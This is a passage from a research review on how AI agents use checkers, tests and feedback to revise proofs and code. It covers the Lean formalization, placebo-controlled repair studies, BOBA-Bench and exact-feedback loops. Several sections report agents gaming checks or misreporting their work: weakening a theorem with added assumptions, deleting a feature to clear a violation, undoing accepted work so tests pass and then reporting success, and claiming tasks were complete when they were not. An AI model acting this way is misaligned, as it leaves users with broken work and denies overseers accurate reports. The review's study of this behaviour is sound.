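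That information came from the answer key, and over three rounds of feedback the model could see up to 12 of the 24 strings used to grade it. With more attempts it passed all 24 strings on every task, but when the researchers searched for further disagreements with the reference pattern, seven of the 30 patterns still failed after extra repairs. The study used only one model and did not test blind resampling.

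Formal mathematics has a similar check that needs no answer key. *Semi-Autonomous Formalization of the Vlasov-Maxwell-Landau Equilibrium* (Ilin, 2026) describes a project in which Claude Code wrote a Lean proof about charged plasma. It sent 220 small lemmas to Aristotle, an automatic prover, which proved 111 and disproved 28. The disproofs exposed missing conditions and false estimates. Without a disproof, an agent has trouble telling a false lemma from a hard one. Aristotle took a median of 29 minutes to disprove a lemma, but 5.6 hours to return an incomplete proof.

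### When the specification is wrong

A checker establishes only what someone has specified, so even a strong guarantee can leave out something users care about. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes machine-checked proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. Claude wrote the proofs and, in some cases, first had to patch bugs it had found. If a program can crash, no revision of the proof can validly show that it can't, so the code has to change.

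EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes proofs for 239 fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of varied inputs to find crashes. The proofs cover every input smaller than 64 megabytes, which no amount of testing could do. But they assume a mathematical model of the processor and operating system, and they rule out only crashes, memory errors and failed internal checks. A library that returned the wrong answer without crashing could still pass.

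An agent can also satisfy a specification in a way its author did not intend. In Wynter's experiment, agents sometimes removed a violation by deleting the file that contained the new feature. Claude Fable 5.1, working alone, removed the feature in 44 of 125 runs. A measure based only on violations would have counted these as repairs. When Fable was given the checker's findings, it still removed the feature in 17 runs. It never did so when a separate check for deleted files was added.

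Errors can also occur in translating ordinary language into formal rules. Ganguly, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Sequent-Prover*, trained models to use Z3, a program that determines whether a set of formal conditions can all hold at once. To prove a claim, the model adds its opposite to the premises. If Z3 finds that the conditions can't all hold, the claim follows.

But suppose a shop's opening time is given as 9 on weekdays and 10 on Saturdays, and the model leaves the days out of the premises. The premises then contradict each other, because the same opening time equals both 9 and 10, and adding more premises can't fix this. Any conclusion follows from contradictory premises, so Z3 would also confirm that the shop opens at noon.

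Ganguly and colleagues therefore require the premises to be consistent before they count a claim as proved. Their training examples also had to reach the right answer and use the solver in a way that reflected the question. Training raised the share of problems that a 4-billion-parameter model solved in all four attempts from 64.1% to 91.7%. A consistency check still misses some bad translations. If the model writes 8 instead of 9 for the weekday opening time, the premises are consistent but the conclusion is wrong.

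In Ilin's project, the main theorem gradually became weaker. Li and Li's models could not change the statement they had to prove, but Claude Code wrote both the statement and the proof. When a lemma was difficult, it tended to add the lemma to the theorem's assumptions. Lean accepted each version because the proof did follow from the assumptions. An agent could even "prove" any theorem this way, by assuming its conclusion. The main theorem eventually had 42 assumptions, most of which Claude should have proved.

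Ilin repeatedly told the agent that leaving a gap marked "sorry" was better than adding an unnecessary assumption. The final theorem had 12 assumptions. The project also included a proof that some solution satisfies all 12, which rules out the possibility that the theorem is true only because it applies to nothing.

One error remained after all of this. The theorem was supposed to cover smooth functions, but the Lean term in the statement meant "analytic", a stricter condition that many smooth functions fail. The proof was valid for the narrower theorem, so the kernel accepted it. Neither Claude nor Ilin noticed the error in ten days of work. After Ilin announced the result, Sébastien Gouëzel, a maintainer of Lean's library, found it in the only line he had checked.

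## Repairing code from failed tests compared with trying again

Most programs have no formal specification, so programmers check them with tests, which run a program on chosen inputs and compare its output with the expected result. Coding agents usually run tests, read what failed, edit the program and repeat. Tests can help select a program, because the agent can stop at the first one that passes, and they can guide the next attempt, because the model can read what went wrong.

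### Selection and guidance

Suppose a model solves a task in 20% of attempts, and only correct programs pass the tests. If the model makes five independent attempts, the probability that at least one is correct is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%, and running the tests shows which one. The model can reach this success rate without reading any test output.

Now suppose that reading the output misleads the model, so that each retry succeeds only 10% of the time. The loop still solves the task with probability 1 − 0.8 × 0.9⁴, or 48%. Compared with a single attempt, feedback appears to add 28 points, even though it halved each retry's chance of success.

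Some of the early evidence for repair doesn't rule out that the gains came from simply trying again. Two methods from 2023, Reflexion and Self-Debugging, made repair popular, and both reported gains. In Reflexion, the model writes a short lesson after a failed attempt and reads it before the next one. Verma points out that the evidence for Reflexion came from comparisons with a model that got no retry. In Self-Debugging, the model sees the result of running its program. *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (Arimbur, 2026) lists Self-Debugging's feedback as error messages, test traces and the model's explanation of its own code.

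Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023), in *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, asked whether extra attempts would work as well as repairing failed programs. Their system wrote several programs, ran the tests, and had the model explain each failure and repair the program. They compared this method with generating the same total number of programs independently, counting repairs in the total. A task counted as solved if any program passed, so both methods benefited from selection among several programs.

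Whether repair worked better than trying again depended on how the system divided its attempts between first drafts and repairs. On 300 harder programming problems, GPT-4's success rate was 5% higher with ten first drafts and one repair of each than with 20 independent programs. With two first drafts and ten repairs of each, it was 3% lower than with 22 independent programs. Olausson and colleagues suggest that writing more first drafts makes it more likely that one is close enough to correct to be worth repairing. They also found it hard to predict when repair would work better, because models tend to repair programs well on the same tasks they can solve by starting again.

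Repairs succeeded more often when the explanation of the failure was better. When human programmers rather than GPT-4 explained the failures, the share of repaired programs that passed rose from 33.3% to 52.6%. Weaker models also did better with explanations from stronger ones. A test failure can therefore guide a repair if a person or model interprets it well, though a good explanation may also give away part of the solution.

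### A placebo for test feedback

A repair prompt usually gives the model another attempt, the failed program and the test output all at once. Placebo-controlled studies separate their effects, as a drug trial separates the effect of a drug from the effect of taking a pill.

Suppose a program should return the second-largest distinct number in a list, but returns 5 for the list 5, 5, 3. In Verma's design, the retry prompt has one of four forms:

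- blind resampling, with only the original task;
- a placebo, which adds the failed program and says that it is incorrect;
- test feedback, which adds the failed program and reports that the list 5, 5, 3 should give 3 but gave 5;
- reflection, which adds an instruction to diagnose the failure in words before rewriting the program.

The difference between the first two shows the effect of seeing the failed program, and the difference between the placebo and test feedback shows the effect of the content of the test output.

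Verma used 378 short Python tasks and three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder, including the 1.5-billion-parameter model for which blind resampling beat test feedback. The table shows the share of tasks solved within eight retries.

| Model size | First attempt | Blind resampling | Placebo | Test feedback | Reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 56.6% | 74.9% | 68.8% | 68.8% | 68.8% |
| 3 billion | 59.8% | 77.8% | 70.9% | 73.5% | 74.3% |
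| 7 billion | 70.9% | 82.0% | 80.2% | 81.0% | 82.8% |

For the smallest model, blind retries with tests to select among them added 18.3 points. Showing the model its failed program reduced that gain by 6.1 points. Adding the test output recovered none of this loss and made no significant difference at any model size. At 7 billion parameters, the four methods did not differ significantly.

Verma attributes the loss to anchoring. When the prompt contained the previous attempt, 33 to 68% of retries were nearly identical to it, compared with 2 to 14% under blind resampling. Reflection reduced this copying by about a third. But for the largest model, it used 2.5 times as many tokens as blind resampling, and the gain of 0.8 points could easily be chance. Prompt length alone doesn't seem to be the problem, because adding two solved programs from other tasks had no significant effect.

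Verma repeated the experiment with another family of models and found that the penalty for seeing the failed program shrank as first attempts improved, from 13.8 points for a model that solved 20.1% of tasks at first to 1.9 points for one that solved 70.9%. Verma attributes this to better models having better failed programs to copy. But part of the trend arises because better models have fewer failures to retry. Measured as a share of failed first attempts, the penalty seems to shrink only among the better models. It was 14 to 18% in all four configurations that solved less than 60% of tasks at first, 11% for the model that started at 61%, and 7% for the one that started at 71%.

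### Tasks that survived eight attempts

In *Falsification, Not Exposure*, İşcan found that test output helped on harder cases. The study used three models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters and 290 model-task pairs in which eight earlier programs had all failed the visible tests. Each method then had four attempts, and a solution had to pass both the visible tests and hidden ones.

| Added to the task | Solved, out of 290 |
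|---|---|
| Nothing (blind resampling) | 26 |
| Instruction to correct a failed solution | 23 |
| Failed program and the instruction | 8 |
| Failed tests only | 15 |
| Failed program, the instruction and generic advice | 11 |
| Failed program, the instruction and failed tests | 26 |

The placebo was generic advice with the same layout and number of points as the list of failed tests, which gave up to six inputs with their expected outputs. With the real tests, the models solved 22 cases that they missed with the placebo and missed 7 that they solved with it, a net gain of 15. But this gain only offset the harm done by showing the models the program. Blind resampling solved as many cases as repair with the real tests, though largely different ones, with each method solving 20 that the other missed.

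Anchoring may not be the whole explanation. When the models received the failed tests without the program, they had nothing to copy but still solved fewer cases than when they received only the task, though that difference could be due to chance.

Differences in task selection and prompts may explain why test output helped in İşcan's study but not in Verma's. Verma retried every task that failed once, including many that a second attempt would have solved anyway, so feedback had less room to improve the results. İşcan had removed those tasks. İşcan's prompt also included the program that had passed the most visible tests so far, whereas Verma's included the previous attempt. A specific test failure may be more useful when the program is closer to correct.

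The conflict may also be smaller than it looks. İşcan's net gain of 15 in 290 is about 5 points, and Verma found a statistically insignificant gain of 2.6 points for the 3-billion-parameter model. İşcan's gain was also inconsistent. The placebo did slightly better on 60 other cases, and the real tests led by only one case in a later test on 69 cases where an earlier program had come close. İşcan's follow-up, *Form, Not Content?* (2026), gave small models information learned from past errors, both in prompts and through further training, but neither method reliably beat a matched placebo. Test output seems to help small models little, if at all, and no kind of feedback reliably beat blind resampling in either Verma's study or İşcan's.

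### Pointing to the faulty lines

A test can also help locate a fault, because some lines run mainly when the program fails. Jha (2026), in *Does Fault Localization Beat a Fresh Attempt?*, gave each line a suspicion score:

score = *f* / √(*F*(*f* + *s*))

Here *F* is the number of failed tests, and *f* and *s* are the numbers of failed and successful tests that run the line. If two tests fail and only those two run a line, the line scores 1. If six successful tests also run it, it scores 0.5.

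Jha had three models of 26 to 32 billion parameters rewrite only the most suspicious lines of failed programs, and compared this with rewriting the same number of lines elsewhere and with writing a new program. Of the 488 failed programs, 212 passed every visible test, and only 44 had a usable location to rewrite. Jha therefore added tests that a real user would not have, which raised that number to 177.

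On these 177 programs, 10.1% of fresh attempts succeeded, compared with 4.3% of rewrites of suspicious lines and 1.1% of rewrites elsewhere. Targeting suspicious lines may help, but its advantage over targeting a random location was not statistically reliable in any single model. Fresh attempts were reliably better in two of the three models, and in a fourth model that Jha tested separately.

Rewriting a few lines takes about 22 tokens, compared with 371 for a fresh program, but 16 of these small rewrites together solved only 6.8% of the tasks, fewer than a single fresh attempt. In almost half of the rewrites, the model wrote back exactly the lines that Jha had removed. Allowing it to replace about five lines instead of one greatly reduced this copying, but fresh attempts still did better.

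This experiment tested a particular kind of guidance, in which the model had to keep the rest of the program and did not receive the failed test. The result is therefore stronger evidence against forcing a small edit than against reading test output.

The 212 programs that passed every visible test are also a problem for selection, because a loop that stops when those tests pass would accept all of them. The same problem arose in İşcan's experiment, where blind resampling produced a program that passed the visible tests in 42 cases, but it produced one that also passed the hidden tests in only 26.

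### Repair by stronger models

The placebo studies used short programs, and showing a failed program most clearly harmed models with 3 billion parameters or fewer. Arimbur's results suggest that repair becomes more competitive as models improve. Up to four repair rounds raised the scores of all seven models tested, although scores could not have fallen because every passing program was kept. The table compares repair with five independent attempts on HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems.

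| Model | With repair | Five independent attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.8% | 79.9% |
| Qwen3 32B | 92.7% | 92.7% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 89.6% | 86.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.3% | 90.9% |

Repair beat trying again by six problems for Scout and by four for the 70B model, whose first-attempt score varied by three points between runs. The two methods also used different sampling settings, and there was no placebo, so the comparison can't show how much the error message itself helped.

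Arimbur also reports that repair used fewer tokens with the 70B model, 112,000 compared with 231,000 for independent attempts. But repair stopped as soon as a program passed, while independent attempts seem to have always produced all five programs. At about 280 tokens per program, independent attempts would have needed only about 70,000 tokens if they had also stopped at the first program that passed.

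Repair rates varied with the kind of error. The models eventually repaired about 77% of programs that used an undefined name, but only 45% of those that ran and gave a wrong answer. The error message for an undefined name identifies the fault, but when a program gives a wrong answer, the model has to find the fault itself.

*What Does a Repair Agent Gain from Remembering Its Failure?* (Ye, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested retries on 75 real bugs in open-source Python projects. The agent, running on gpt-5.4-mini, could inspect files, edit code and run tests, but had only eight steps. It failed 181 of 449 first attempts. The researchers then restored the original code and retried each failure, giving the agent different records of what had happened. The lesson in the table uses the same idea as Reflexion.

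| Record of the failed attempt | Fixed the bug | Of these, failed other tests | Fixed the bug and passed the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.8% | 3 of 54 | 28.2% |
| Shortened transcript | 39.2% | 11 of 71 | 33.1% |
| Lesson written by the model | 37.2% | 3 of 67 | 35.6% |
| Summary of the failed tests | 35.4% | 9 of 64 | 30.4% |
| Lesson and summary | 39.8% | 16 of 72 | 30.9% |

Every record raised the share of bugs fixed, but no increase was statistically significant. When the researchers also ran the projects' full test suites, some of the apparent gains shrank. Agents that had seen earlier test output more often wrote fixes that failed tests the correct version passes. They may have aimed too narrowly at the tests they had seen, but these counts are small, and the researchers added the check after seeing the main results.

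In a later run, the researchers added a control in which the agent learned only that an earlier attempt had failed. With this notice, gpt-5.4-mini fixed 31% of the bugs, compared with 28% for a plain retry and 43% with the transcript. The difference between the notice and the transcript was significant. The larger gpt-5.4 fixed 41% with the notice, 48% with a plain retry and 58% with the transcript. Those differences were not significant.

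For these models, seeing an earlier attempt probably does no harm and may help. The transcript's main effect was to keep the agent working. The agent left the source code unchanged in 31% of plain retries, compared with 14% of retries with the transcript. When it did edit something, it nearly always chose the right file, with or without the transcript. An agent allowed more than eight steps might give up less often and gain less from the transcript. Even the plain retry began with the output of a test run on the buggy code, so the experiment measures the value of remembering a failed attempt, not the value of having test evidence.

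### Whether running the code is worth the cost

Running tests takes time, fills the prompt with output and requires a working copy of each project's software environment. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *To Run or Not to Run* that agents ran tests an average of 8.8 times per task in 7,745 public records of their work. They then examined what happens when agents can't run tests.

The researchers asked three agents to fix 200 bugs from SWE-bench, a collection of real problems reported in open-source projects. In one condition, the agents could run code freely. In the other, they were told not to run the project's tests or scripts, and the software needed to run them was missing. The agents never saw the official tests used to grade their fixes.

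| Agent and model | Set of 100 bugs | Fixed without running code | Fixed with free use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Lite | 63% | 64% |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Verified | 64% | 67% |
| Codex, GPT-5.2 | Lite | 74% | 73% |
| Codex, GPT-5.2 | Verified | 73% | 75% |
| OpenCode, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Lite | 7% | 6% |
| OpenCode, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Verified | 13% | 14% |

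For the two commercial agents, unrestricted use of code execution added an average of only 1.25 points. Without code execution, Claude Code used 56 to 62% fewer tokens and took about half the time. Codex used only 1 to 13% fewer tokens.

This is a serious objection to the idea that external signals make revision work. The agents had a source of new evidence, used it often and gained almost nothing. Claude Code sometimes got round the instruction, but the result was similar when Lin and colleagues blocked the commands. It then fixed 63% of the Verified bugs, compared with 67% when it could use the commands freely.

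Only one of the six comparisons met the researchers' standard for showing that the two conditions were within five points of each other, so the data don't prove that running code has no effect. The models may also have memorized some of the published fixes. Lin and colleagues argue against this partly on the grounds that Qwen2.5-Coder's training data predates the Verified set, but the projects had published the fixes before anyone collected them into a benchmark.

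The agents' tests seem to have been poor at both selection and guidance. Claude Code usually found the right file without running anything, and in its successful runs, only about half of the tests it ran before editing helped locate the bug. A test that passes on a wrong program also gives the agent no reason to revise it. Claude Code saw at least one of its own tests pass for 81% of the bugs that it failed to fix in both conditions and for which it tested its edits. For Codex, the figure was 100%.

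Better tests could have raised the success rate without any new attempts. On 37 of the 400 combinations of commercial agent and bug, exactly one of the two conditions produced a correct fix. A perfect test for choosing between the two fixes would have raised the success rate to about 74%, roughly four points higher than with free use of code.

The weaker open model did best when limited to one test run, fixing 14% of the Lite bugs and 17% of the Verified ones. When it could run tests freely, their output crowded its limited context, and it more often ended without a fix. Each task in the study was a single bug fix, not a long chain of coding requests. Running code may be more useful for problems such as slow programs, where the agent needs a measurement that it can't get by reading the code.

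## Coding agents that report wrong work as finished

Every bug fix in Lin and colleagues' study started from the developers' own code, so a wrong fix could not affect the next task. In ordinary use, wrong work that an agent reports as finished stays in the project, and later changes build on it. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Alejandro Cuadron and Arpit Gupta of Amazon measured how often this happens and how much harm it does.

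### Twenty requests in a row

Their benchmark, BOBA-Bench, has 280 chains of 20 requests, drawn from the histories of 140 open-source Python projects. Each request describes a change that the project's developers made. The agent receives each request in a new conversation, along with the code left from the previous one. After the agent submits its work, a separate program runs hidden tests for this request and all the earlier ones. The agent never sees the results, and the next request follows whether or not the tests pass.

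In one chain, request 8 was for three labels that a programmer can attach to a function. Two of them had to turn the function into a command when used alone. GPT-5.6 Sol did this correctly. Request 9 was to make all three labels work together on one function. The agent, in a new conversation, saw that the labels were only one change old, concluded that there was no earlier behaviour to preserve, and rewrote them. All 41 visible tests of that part of the program passed, and the agent reported the work complete. But the labels no longer worked alone, and two hidden tests from request 8 failed for the rest of the chain.

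A chain counts as complete if the final code passes every hidden test. Ten agents completed 51% of chains on average, ranging from 39% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 67% for Claude Opus 5.5. Only 39% of attempts got through all 20 requests without missing one or breaking something that had worked.

The paper also gives several different success rates for single requests. Agents complete about 95% of requests when they start from the developers' own code. Within the chains, they introduce no new failure in about 91% of requests. But they leave everything requested so far working after only 66 to 84% of requests, depending on the agent, because old failures tend to remain. Only 27% of the tests that failed at some point ever passed again.

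An agent with a 95% chance of getting each request right would get 20 in a row right only 36% of the time, so a constant error rate accounts for most of the drop from 95% to 51%. The comparison alone doesn't show that one mistake causes others.

Flaws in the benchmark may also have caused some of the failures. A language model wrote the requests from the hidden tests, and no human has reviewed them. Another model re-examined suspicious cases and attributed 795 of 4,787 failures, or about one in six, to the test, usually because it required more than the request had stated.

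### Who wrote the code and whether it had been verified

An agent might do worse in a chain because its own code is harder to build on than a developer's. To test this, Cuadron and Gupta gave agents the same request on two versions of a project. Both had passed all the hidden tests so far, but the agent had written the earlier changes in one and the developers had written them in the other. Across eleven models, success on the agent's version was between 3.6 points lower and 0.8 points higher, about 1 point lower on average. (This leaves out the hardest projects, since each model failed to produce a verified version for 40 to 64 of the 140.)

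The effect of an unnoticed failure was much larger. In a second experiment, five agents continued working after wrongly reporting a request as finished. The table shows how often their work on the next request failed that request's own tests, excluding failures carried over from earlier work.

| Model | After verified work | After one unnoticed failure | Same requests as in the previous column, from the developers' code |
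|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.8% | 21.8% | 13.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 4.3% | 28.5% | 13.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 9.6% | 25.0% | 5.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.9% | 30.4% | – |
| GLM-5.2 | 11.9% | 29.3% | – |

The failure rate nearly tripled on average, but the last column shows that requests following a failure are often harder anyway. This explains up to half of the increase for Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra. The remaining difference is 9 to 19 points, and for Fable 5 it could be chance. So an unnoticed mistake makes later ones more likely, but by less than the raw comparison suggests.

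BOBA-Bench probably makes mistakes easier to miss than they would be in a real project, because it hides the tests for earlier requests. Developers normally add tests with each change, and those tests help whoever works on the code next catch mistakes. When Cuadron and Gupta left the earlier tests visible, success on the next request rose by 4 to 5 points for the two models with clean data, partly because the tests also revealed names that later requests required.

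### Tests that share the program's mistake

The agents ran tests before 97% of submissions, but 59% of the failed requests followed a run in which every test passed. Requests failed 8.3% of the time after such a run, and the paper's figures imply about 9% without one. A final passing run is therefore almost no evidence that the work is right, though testing may have led the agents to fix mistakes earlier.

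Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *ExecCritic*, describe how a coding agent can report wrong work as finished. Suppose a function fails only when it receives an empty list. An agent that overlooks this case may change how the function handles other lists and then write a test that uses only those lists. The test passes because it and the code come from the same incomplete reading of the problem.

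Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, measured how much seeing faulty code first affects the tests a model writes. They had five models write programs for standard programming tasks and kept the programs that ran but gave wrong answers. The model that wrote each faulty program then wrote tests for the task, either in the same conversation or in a new one with only the task description. A test counted as detecting the fault if it failed on the faulty program and passed on a correct one.

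Tests written after the faulty program detected about 14% of the faults, while tests written from the description alone detected 25%. Every model showed the same pattern. Asking the model to reason step by step or to check its tests did not remove the disadvantage. The number of tests did not explain it, and neither did coverage, the share of a program's lines that the tests run, which was above 95% in both conditions. The tests ran the faulty lines but often checked for the wrong result.

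Both rates are low partly because Konstantinou and colleagues chose the fault that was hardest to detect for each task. Still, three quarters of the faults went undetected in a new conversation, because a model can misread the same description twice.

Tests written separately can also reject correct code. Cuadron and Gupta had four models write tests from a request alone, then ran the tests on the developers' correct code. The code passed only 30 to 56% of the test suites. An agent that trusted the remaining suites would have changed correct code to pass them.

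### Models as reviewers of finished code

Another option is to ask a model to review each change. Cuadron and Gupta took 109 wrong implementations by each of the ten agents and paired each one with a correct implementation of the same request by the same agent. All ten models then reviewed all 2,180 programs. They could run the code and write tests, but did not know which agent had written each one. Their verdicts were right 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

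| Reviewer | Wrong programs accepted | Correct programs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.8% | 1.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 77.0% | 7.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54.9% | 41.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 40.4% | 58.4% |

Seven of the ten models were lenient and accepted 77 to 95% of the wrong programs. The three GPT models were strict and rejected 41 to 58% of the correct ones. Most submissions in practice are correct, so a strict model rejects many correct programs for each wrong one it catches. If 9 of 100 submissions are wrong, GPT-6 Astra would catch about 5 and reject 53 correct ones. Claude Opus 5.5, the best of the ten, would catch 2 and reject 7 correct ones.

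Reviewers did far better in Farrag's study, but they were checking short programs with planted bugs. The wrong programs here were parts of larger projects, and the agents that wrote them had usually tested them before submitting, so the obvious mistakes were gone. Some also failed only because a hidden test checked for something the request did not mention, which no reviewer could have known.

The strict reviewers were much more lenient with their own work. They accepted 68 to 82% of their own wrong programs, compared with 37 to 52% of other models', and rejected fewer of their own correct ones. The programs had no authorship labels like those in Tsui's experiments, so labels can't explain the difference. A likelier explanation is that a model interprets a request the same way when it writes the code and when it reviews it.

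### What one message achieves

Cuadron and Gupta then tested how little outside evidence an agent needs. After a failed request, the agent received a message that external verification had failed and that it should fix the code, with no explanation of what was wrong. It had one chance to repair its work before the next request. The message is an oracle label because it was sent based on the hidden tests' results, but a user who tries a feature and finds it broken could send the same one.

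They ran the experiment in two settings. In the benchmark's normal setting, the repair took place in a new conversation. In the other, the whole chain took place in one conversation, so the agent could still see how it had done the work. The paper reports different measures for different groups of models, so the results are easy to confuse.

| Setting | Measure | No message | With the message |
|---|---|---|---|
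| New conversations, ten models | Chains completed | 38–67% | 45–74% |
| New conversations, ten models | Newly failing tests that passed after the next request | 8–30% | 28–60% |
| New conversations, ten models | Chains in which a working test broke | 21–44% | 26–50% |
| New conversations, two models | Failures repaired in one round | – | 13–17% |
| One conversation, five models | Chains completed | 28–66% | 41–78% |
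| One conversation, five models | Failures repaired in one round | – | 29–45% |

In the normal setting, average completion rose from 51% to 59%. The gain ranged from 1 point for GPT-5.6 Sol to 22 points for GLM-5.3, and three of the ten gains could be due to chance. For all ten agents, the message also increased the share of chains in which a previously passing test failed. An agent in a new conversation has to work out what the earlier code was for before repairing it, and sometimes damages other features in the process.

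In the single-conversation setting, a successful repair seemed to remove the effect of a failure on later work. The next request failed in 3 to 12% of cases after a successful repair and in 23 to 31% after a failed one. The failures that agents could repair may have been less serious, so the repair itself may not explain the whole difference.

**Repeating the message** in the same conversation brought diminishing returns. GPT-5.6 Sol had repaired 30% of its failures after one round, 44% after three and 54% after eight. Kimi K3 had repaired 59% after eight. No round after the fourth added more than 3 percentage points for either model.

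**Naming the failing tests** worked better than the bare message. The agent still couldn't read the tests, but a test's name often hints at the feature involved. Both models repaired about 46% of their failures in one round with the names, and needed about three rounds of the bare message to repair as many. The difference was larger in new conversations, where Claude Opus 5.5 repaired 44.5% with the names, 16.8% with one bare message and 28.8% with four. But the agent also broke a working test more often when it was given the names, in 12.0% of cases compared with 7.2%.

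**Restarting without a message** did not help. When three models continued from the same broken code in a new conversation, the next request failed about as often as before for two of them and 4 points more often for Fable 5. Nobody asked the agent to redo the failed request, so this differs from blind resampling. The paper has no condition where the agent discards the failed work and restarts from the last verified version, so we can't tell from it whether repair is better than another attempt. Extra attempts do have some value, since at least one of eight attempts at a whole chain succeeded for 71% of chains on average, but finding that attempt would require the hidden tests.

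**False alarms** did little harm in a single conversation. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra nearly always edited their correct work when told that it had failed, but about 98% of these edits left it correct. Without any messages, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 44% of 100 sampled chains. Accurate messages raised this to 60%. It completed 58% when one in ten correct submissions also received a false alarm, and 47% when half of them did.

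False alarms did more harm in new conversations. GPT-6.1 Sol broke something in 4 to 5% of false-alarm rounds and repaired 12.6% of real failures. It fails about 9% of requests, so a system that sent the message after every submission would repair about one submission in a hundred and break about four. By the accuracy rule, the message is worth sending only because it mostly follows real failures.

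More specific reports from a user also raise completion rates. In *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements*, Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026) had 12 models develop software in stages. The models completed 51.6% of tasks when the user only added requests and 64.1% when the user also reported failures. Only 15.4% of the failed stages recovered fully within two revisions, because a stage counted as repaired only if everything requested earlier also worked. One in five successful repairs of a single requirement left another unmet.

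### Test results for an older version of the code

A test result applies only to the version of the program that was tested. If an agent edits the program and then rereads the old result, it may try to fix a fault that is no longer there.

In *Looping Is Not Reliability*, Gao, Yang and Yang (2026) gave two small Qwen2.5 models a correct program for each of 27 short programming tasks and asked for a revision, allowing them to return the program unchanged. Some prompts contained the program's real test results, while others contained test failures from an earlier, wrong version, presented as if they described the current one. Each condition had 135 runs.

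The 14-billion-parameter model broke 4 of the 135 correct programs when given current test results and 34 when given outdated ones. In one task, a program had to encode text by moving each letter four places along the alphabet. An earlier version had moved each letter 12 places. When the 7-billion-parameter model was shown that version's failures, it changed the 4 back to 12 in all five runs. The inputs and expected outputs in the report were correct, but the current program already produced those outputs.

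Outdated evidence may not account for all the damage. The larger model also broke 17 of 135 programs when the prompt contained neutral text of the same length, compared with 34 when it contained outdated results, and this difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The smaller model broke 12 programs with outdated results and 5 with current ones. The danger is real, but both models are old and small, and the harm was concentrated in certain tasks.

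The remedy, which is simple to program, is to store a fingerprint of the code with every test result and rerun the tests if the code has changed. Gao and colleagues combined this with a rule that kept the last version to pass an additional set of tests. In a trial with the smaller model, the combination reduced the number of correct programs the model broke from 13 of 135 to none, but also reduced the number of wrong programs it repaired from 100 to 93.

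The tests can also be out of date. In one BOBA-Bench chain, an early request made a program stop writing a colon after a block's name, but two of the project's visible tests still expected the colon. Claude Fable 5 was later asked only to add a function for lists, and it noticed that these tests failed. It first judged the failures to be outside its task, then put the colon back "so all tests pass". This undid work that the hidden tests had accepted, but the model reported success.

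### When the tests become the target

Fable 5 was given a request about lists, but it also edited unrelated code until the visible tests passed. Any loop that stops when its tests pass can go wrong like this. The user wants a program that works in general, but the loop evaluates revisions only by the tests, which check a few cases. If a shop tests a delivery-charge calculator on three orders, a program that stores the right charges for those three would pass even if it charged nothing for every other order.

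A system that keeps revising until its program passes the tests can report wrong work as finished without any intention to cheat. It will accept a wrong program whenever one happens to pass before a correct one appears, and more rounds of revision give it more chances to do so.

Tao and colleagues used SWE-bench Verified to measure how much a poor test harms an agent's bug fixes. One agent wrote a test for each reported bug without seeing any proposed fix. A second agent then revised its own fix for up to five rounds. It could not change the test, and it submitted the fix as soon as the test passed. The second agent always ran on the same Qwen model, so only the source of the tests varied.

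| Tests used for revision | Bugs fixed, according to the official tests |
|---|---|
| None | 61.2% |
| Written by the same Qwen model | 57.3% |
| Written by GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.3% |

Revising code to pass the tests the Qwen model wrote gave worse results than not revising it. Only 22.2% of those tests failed on the original bug and passed on the correct fix. Training the model to write better tests raised this share to 62.2%. When the repairing agent was also trained separately, the system fixed 72.6% of bugs, compared with 68.3% for the trained repairing agent alone. The 4.3-point gain required more computation.

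Agents also fit their work to the visible cases when they build larger systems. *AgentSWE* (2026) tests whether coding agents can build or improve other agents that must handle cases their builders never saw. When the task was to improve an existing agent, no builder closed more than 5% of the remaining gap to the target on average. The builders' records show that the causes included fitting the visible cases and delivering software that looked complete but did not run. Some builders also reported tasks as complete when their own records showed otherwise.

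## When the feedback is exact and the revision still fails

To correct an error, a revision loop has to detect that the answer is wrong, locate the fault and make a change that removes it. Naming the failing tests helped coding agents because it showed them roughly where the fault was. A sound checker can report every fault exactly, but the model still has to make the change, and many models fail at that.

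### A loop that reports every violation

*Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this last step with rules that a program can check completely. Suppose a model has to write exactly 150 words and include four given terms. Its draft contains the terms but has 162 words. The program reports both word counts and instructs the model to delete 12 words. If the model deletes 20, the program then instructs it to add 8. The loop stops when the text meets every requirement or after eight revisions.

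The study tested 19 models on three families of rules, with 480 cases in each family. Exact-length rules work like this example. Word rules require certain words to appear, sometimes at set positions or at the ends of sentences. Sentence rules fix the number of sentences and either ban certain words or limit the length of each sentence. The table shows eight of the models.

| Model | Exact length, first draft | Exact length, final | Word rules, final | Sentence rules, final | Mean of final scores |
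|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.2% | 99.6% | 99.8% | 100.0% | 99.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 7.3% | 99.0% | 98.8% | 99.2% | 99.0% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6.7% | 96.2% | 82.3% | 99.8% | 92.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.5% | 79.4% | 50.8% | 97.3% | 75.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 3.8% | 68.5% | 58.8% | 99.8% | 75.7% |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 2.9% | 43.0% | 65.4% | 98.5% | 69.0% |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.8% | 30.0% | 40.2% | 97.9% | 56.0% |
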